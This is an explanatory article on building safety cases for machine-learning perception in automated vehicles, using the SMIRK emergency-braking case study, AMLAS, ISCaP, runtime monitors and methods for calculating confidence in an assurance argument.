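When a manufacturer recalls cars that drove past closed ramps, it has to show that the repaired software is safe enough to go back on the road. No single test or crash rate can show this, so the manufacturer needs a safety case that combines the separate pieces of evidence and states the assumptions that connect them.

### Claims, evidence and counter-arguments

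Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. They put a broad claim at the top, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets", and divide it into narrower claims until evidence such as a test report can support each one directly. The most common way to draw these trees is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that links the claims.

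For the woman at the kerb, one branch might start with the claim that the car stops for adults who step into its lane. This would rest on a second claim, that the network detects them early enough, supported by 3,000 staged crossings without a miss. By the zero-failure rule, this result supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but only for crossings like the staged ones. The branch therefore also needs a claim that real crossings are similar enough, supported by its own evidence.

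In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers sometimes draw the tree only after making their decisions, and that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Their framework builds on Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which engineers look for *defeaters*, or reasons a claim might be false. They must answer each defeater or openly accept it as residual risk. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, one defeater would be that artificial haze doesn't affect the network the way real fog does.

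Assurance 2.0 also sorts reasoning steps into five kinds: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent one, dividing it, calculating a result and attaching evidence. This helps reviewers because they can ask a different question about each kind. For example, if engineers divide the claim "detects pedestrians in all weather" into dry weather, rain and fog, a reviewer can ask why snow is missing.

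### AMLAS and the SMIRK case

AMLAS, the University of York's method for arguing the safety of machine learning, has six stages and calls for developers to produce 34 items of evidence, including requirements, datasets, test results and an argument for each stage.

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for a simulated car. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) publicly released its software, its data and the complete safety case for its learned component. They believe this is the first full application of AMLAS by people who didn't create the method.

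| Stage | What developers must show | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the system's safety requirements depend on the network | Brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian |
| 2. Requirements | Those requirements in a form that tests can check | Six performance and four robustness requirements |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Images of eight digital people and five simple shapes |
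| 4. Learning | The network meets its requirements on internal test data | 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | It also meets them on data that played no part in development | 208,884 images and a separate team of testers |
| 6. Deployment | The whole system works with the network in place | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with small random changes |

The first stage takes the system's safety requirements as given. SMIRK's case records this as an assumption and cites a separate hazard analysis to support it. If a requirement is wrong, good results in the later stages won't reveal the error.

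SMIRK assists a driver, who remains responsible for the car. When the radar reports an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The monitor is an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images accurately, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. The car brakes only if the monitor accepts the image and the detection passes a few simple rules that reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.

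The team kept the ODD very small so that it could complete the case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The hazard analysis found that SMIRK could cause a death by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something that isn't one. The driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract false braking. The team therefore set limits on both kinds of error. The network must find pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, a figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team adapted most of the other requirements from an earlier paper on pedestrian crossings. It also checked by experiment that 93% suited SMIRK, which can show that the target is achievable,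 but not that missing the other 7% is acceptable.

The team made the images by running each of the eight digital people through the same 616 scenarios. Three people appear only in the development data, two only in the internal tests and three only in the verification data, so the network can't pass by memorizing particular figures. But the three in the verification data are a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker, so the boy is the only child the network is verified on.

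### What the monitor cost

The separate testers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. These are the verification results for four of them:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
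| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the network's performance because the calculation divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The network alone found 99.9% of the pedestrians within 80 metres.

SMIRK reported too many false detections without the monitor, however. Adding the monitor brings them within the limit, but SMIRK then misses two or more times in 2.3% of sequences. The specification's last requirement allows this in only 1% of sequences, while the published results use a limit of 3%. Neither version of SMIRK therefore meets all four requirements as specified, and an assessor would have to ask which limit the team intended.

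The monitor removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for each false detection removed. All the added misses were within 50 metres, and 92% involved the construction worker. Over all distances, his miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the woman's rose from 0.11% to 0.13% and the boy's from 6.1% to 6.4%. Most of the boy's misses were more than 80 metres away.

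Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group and show that the results for the boy meet the limits at the required distances. The construction worker looks like the bigger problem. All the pedestrians appear in the same scenarios, so he should be in about 29,000 of the 87,000 close-range pedestrian images. The monitor's rejections alone would then put the miss rate for him at nearly 9% within 50 metres, above the 7% limit that SMIRK meets on average.

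The monitor may have rejected the road worker because of his clothes, since it learned from three people in casual or business dress. SMIRK's software also makes each rejection permanent, so later frames can't restore a rejected object. The operational design domain includes road workers, and the safety case requires the network to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. In Assurance 2.0, these misses would be a defeater for the claim that it does, and the engineers would have to improve the monitor or openly accept the risk.

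In whole-system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the other 13, which used simple shapes instead. The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, or eight runs counting the random repeats. Eight successful runs are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that SMIRK fails to brake for him less than 31% of the time.

SMIRK still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, one starting with the person 15 metres ahead and the other 20. In the 20-metre scenario, the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before impact, although firm braking over that distance should have slowed it by several metres per second. The radar may have reported the person late. The tests wouldn't have shown this because they measured the braking delay from the moment of the radar's report.

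Borg and colleagues report other limits. A simulator contains only what someone puts in it, so an empty digital field has little that a network could mistake for a person. All the digital pedestrians share one radar signature, and the monitor is so unreliable at close range that the team switches it off within 10 metres. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Its safety case is still more useful to outsiders than a confidential one, because anyone can download and examine the results, including those for the construction worker.

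### From missed frames to crashes

SMIRK's requirements don't show how many collisions would follow if the network found exactly 93% of pedestrians. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found the same gap in other safety cases. One template included a sample claim that the vehicle would have at most 89 crashes per million miles and a second that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but no argument connecting the two figures.

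The ISCaP template connects perception errors to crashes through *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, when a car is waiting to turn left across traffic, missing an oncoming vehicle in one frame may do no harm, but missing it for a second could make the car turn in front of it. Engineers can define such errors precisely, for instance as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames.

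In simplified form, the crash rate due to perception errors is at most

Σ *λ*(*Sᵢ*) × *P*(*Mᵢ* | *Sᵢ*)

where *λ*(*Sᵢ*) is how often the car meets situation *i*, and *P*(*Mᵢ* | *Sᵢ*) is the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors in it. Engineers then divide that probability by conditions that affect only perception.

Suppose the car waits to turn left with an oncoming vehicle too close once every 20 miles. In glare, which affects 10% of these turns, the network misses the vehicle for long enough to cause a crash 1 time in 1,000. Without glare it does so 1 time in 100,000. The combined probability is

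0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000109

or one crash in about 180,000 miles. Glare causes 92% of these crashes, so the developers know what to improve first. They also have a target that testers can measure on recorded sequences, which an average score over single frames doesn't provide. SMIRK's requirement for five-image sequences is a step in this direction. Its permanent rejections would also matter more in such an analysis than in a count of frames, because one error by the monitor leads to a long run of missed detections.

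Salay and colleagues make every step above the evidence deductive, so if the lowest claims are true, the top claim must be true. Only the lowest claims are open to doubt. One of them is that the patterns include every dangerous misperception, which is as hard to establish as the completeness of the scenario list in BMW's risk budget. The argument also assumes that all other components work as designed.

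### Covering what the tests leave open

A narrow ODD removes many untested situations from the case, as long as the car can tell when it is leaving the ODD. SMIRK's team first gave the monitor the whole camera image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But the monitor couldn't distinguish simple shapes from pedestrians, because the background obscured the difference. The final monitor examines only the area around a detected object, so it no longer checks the whole scene.

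In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose monitoring operating conditions directly. In their example, a self-parking car feeds measurements of light, rain, fog and speed into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, as it drives. The network estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

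The researchers refine the limits on each condition by having a program learn rules from simulated drives, but the limits still need human review. One published rule treats a car travelling at more than 57 km/h in heavy rain as inside the ODD if visibility is 2.6 kilometres or less, and outside it if visibility is better. An engineer would immediately reject this rule as backwards, but might miss a subtler mistake.

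Using several sensors helps only if the software combines them suitably. SMIRK brakes only when both its radar and its camera network report something, which reduces needless braking but means that a miss by either one can prevent braking. If each independently misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, SMIRK misses about 2 in 1,000. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian would miss about 1 in a million, but it would also brake for either sensor's false detections. The true miss rate would be higher if the sensors shared a weakness, as in BMW's three-sensor example. The parking car has a more obvious shared weakness, because its emergency brake relies on the same object detector it is meant to back up. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the emergency brake does not respond either.

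Monitors have the same problem if they learn from the same data as the detector. SMIRK's monitor rejected every simple shape in the verification images, but telling a cube from a person in an empty field is an easy task. When Henriksson and colleagues set their monitors to catch 95% of unfamiliar photographs from 200 classes, the monitors also rejected 46% to 72% of the familiar images. The researchers also found that monitors generally performed better on the more accurate versions of each network saved during training. A manufacturer that retrains its detector therefore needs to test the monitor again, even if the monitor itself has not changed.

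The right response to an alarm depends on whether a human is driving. When SMIRK's monitor rejects an image, the car doesn't brake, because the driver can act. In a driverless car, not braking could be fatal. It would be safer to treat an unfamiliar object as an obstacle and slow down. The car would then have braked correctly for most of the 2,762 pedestrians the monitor rejected.

But a fallback stop has its own risks, such as a collision from behind, so false alarms must be rare. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejected one frame in a million and stopped the car each time would cause a needless stop about every 28 hours of driving. Waiting for several rejections in a row would reduce these stops, but the car would respond later to real danger.

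Field monitoring can test the remaining assumptions. Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for concentrating on development, and make the period after release one of the three main branches of their own framework. A manufacturer with a system like SMIRK could record every case in which the radar reports an object on a collision course and the monitor rejects it. Engineers reviewing the recordings would soon find construction workers among the rejected objects, but they wouldn't find people whom both the radar and the camera had missed.

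### What engineers report

Much of the published experience comes from a series of Swedish projects called SMILE, which began in 2016 and later produced SMIRK. For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Borg, Englund and colleagues held monthly workshops with specialists from AB Volvo, Volvo Cars and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. They compared what they heard with a literature review and a survey of engineers outside the project.

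The workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep networks, for example by calling for engineers to review source code. The researchers recommended borrowing methods from aerospace, testing whole systems in simulation and adding monitors that reject unfamiliar input. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 have since filled much of the gap in the standards. The workshops involved a few organisations in one country, and the questionnaire used a convenience sample, so the results may not represent the wider industry.

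The engineers who built SMIRK reported that they took a long time to agree on what a "false detection" was. If the network's box overlapped the labelled one too little, it counted as a false detection, even though the car would have been right to brake for the person inside it. They recommend training project teams on such terms. They also found that choosing the best version of a network requires a safety decision. YOLOv5's default formula gives 90% of the weight to an average over ten overlap thresholds, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. The team used only the 0.5 threshold because it was easier to explain to an assessor.

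Companies were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply legal liability, so the team had to remove most of the information about which partner had done what. The team acknowledges that this weakens the research. A commercial manufacturer couldn't leave this information out, because an assessor needs to know who made a judgement and whether that person was independent.

Effort is also a concern. The SMIRK team found that the safety case was large even for one pedestrian on an empty road. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) report that practitioners in a more recent survey named extra effort as a key barrier to adding a confidence assessment to a safety case.

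### Calculating confidence in the argument

A confidence assessment estimates how strongly an assessor should believe the top claim. Diemert and Weber compare three methods that calculate this from judgements about the evidence. In the first, by Hobbs and Lloyd, engineers give each piece of evidence a probability and specify how much each claim depends on the claims below it. In the second, by Idmessaoud and colleagues, engineers judge how acceptable each piece of evidence is and how sure they are of that judgement. In Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed, engineers choose among nine levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", and write rules for combining them.

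Suppose a claim needs all the claims below it to be true. If those are independent, the first method gives

*B* = (1 − *k*) × Π (1 − *wᵢ*(1 − *bᵢ*))

where *bᵢ* is the belief in each supporting claim, *wᵢ* is how much the main claim depends on it, and *k* is the doubt that would remain if all of them were true. In the stop-sign example, an engineer might give 0.95 to the test result and 0.6 to the claim that artificial haze resembles fog. With full dependence on both and *k* at 0.05, the belief that the network works in fog is 0.54. A colleague who gives the haze claim 0.9 gets 0.81. The calculation shows exactly where they disagree, but it can't settle which of them is right.

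Belief at the top of the tree also depends on the tree's depth. With *k* at 0.05 on each of ten levels, belief at the top of a single chain can't exceed 0.60, even with perfect evidence at the bottom. An engineer who finds that too low could raise the limit to 0.90 by changing *k* to 0.01, so a reviewer needs to see the reasons for each setting as well as the final number.

Diemert and Weber estimate the work involved in an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, based on the size of six published cases.

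| Method | Decisions if engineers specify everything | Decisions with sensible defaults | Hours with defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Hobbs and Lloyd | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Idmessaoud and colleagues | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

These hours are a small addition to a project that takes years. But they rest on assumed times of five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about combining claims. The defaults also assume that only one step in five needs detailed attention. Evidence accounts for about 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. If each of its 132 pieces took an hour to judge, the total would be about 134 hours. An hour seems modest for deciding whether German images can represent British roads. The slowest method takes twice as long mainly because it requires answers to two questions about each piece of evidence, at five minutes each. The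 study estimates only effort and doesn't test whether systems with higher calculated confidence are safer.

### When one network does the driving

AMLAS and ISCaP both rely on a component whose output engineers can check. ISCaP defines a misperception as an output that differs from the correct one, such as a list of objects that leaves out a real car. A network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may not produce such a list. It outputs a path, and several paths may be safe, so there may be no single correct output to compare it with.

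Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from Wayve, apply their framework to this kind of system. They divide the safety case by stage of work instead of by software component, with main branches for requirements, testing and the period after release. Each branch considers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This organises evidence about how a company built its network, but it doesn't replace a miss rate. A company could document all six factors carefully and still have a network that drives too close to wheelchair users.

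*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers a newer variant, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and an explanation in words. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. The paper therefore offers two reusable argument patterns, one for showing that a car rejects dangerous instructions and one for showing that it accepts safe ones. The researchers apply them to SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in the CARLA simulator, in nine situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing.

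The patterns address a hazard that AMLAS wasn't designed for, but they leave the claim about perception broad. They say SimLingo must "process information properly" from its camera, without specifying a distance, miss rate or class of road user. This matters because the car can refuse to reverse into a child only if the network has responded to the child in the image. The requirement to accept safe instructions comes partly from the simulator's scoring, which gives penalty points to a car that ignores them. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a manufacturer would need to link the requirement to harm on the road.

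Engineers can still turn component requirements into requirements for the whole car. For example, they can require the car to stop before reaching a pedestrian in a stated share of staged crossings, instead of requiring her position to within 50 centimetres. This works with any design and also covers planning errors. But a car that stops may have reacted to a shadow or the vehicle ahead, and if it doesn't stop, engineers can't tell from the failure alone whether the network missed her or misjudged her path.

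Developers could also train the network to produce a list of objects alongside its steering, and apply the kind of requirement SMIRK uses to that list. The list would support a safety case only if there were evidence that the steering depends on the same information, because the network could list a wheelchair user while the car drove on as if the road were empty.
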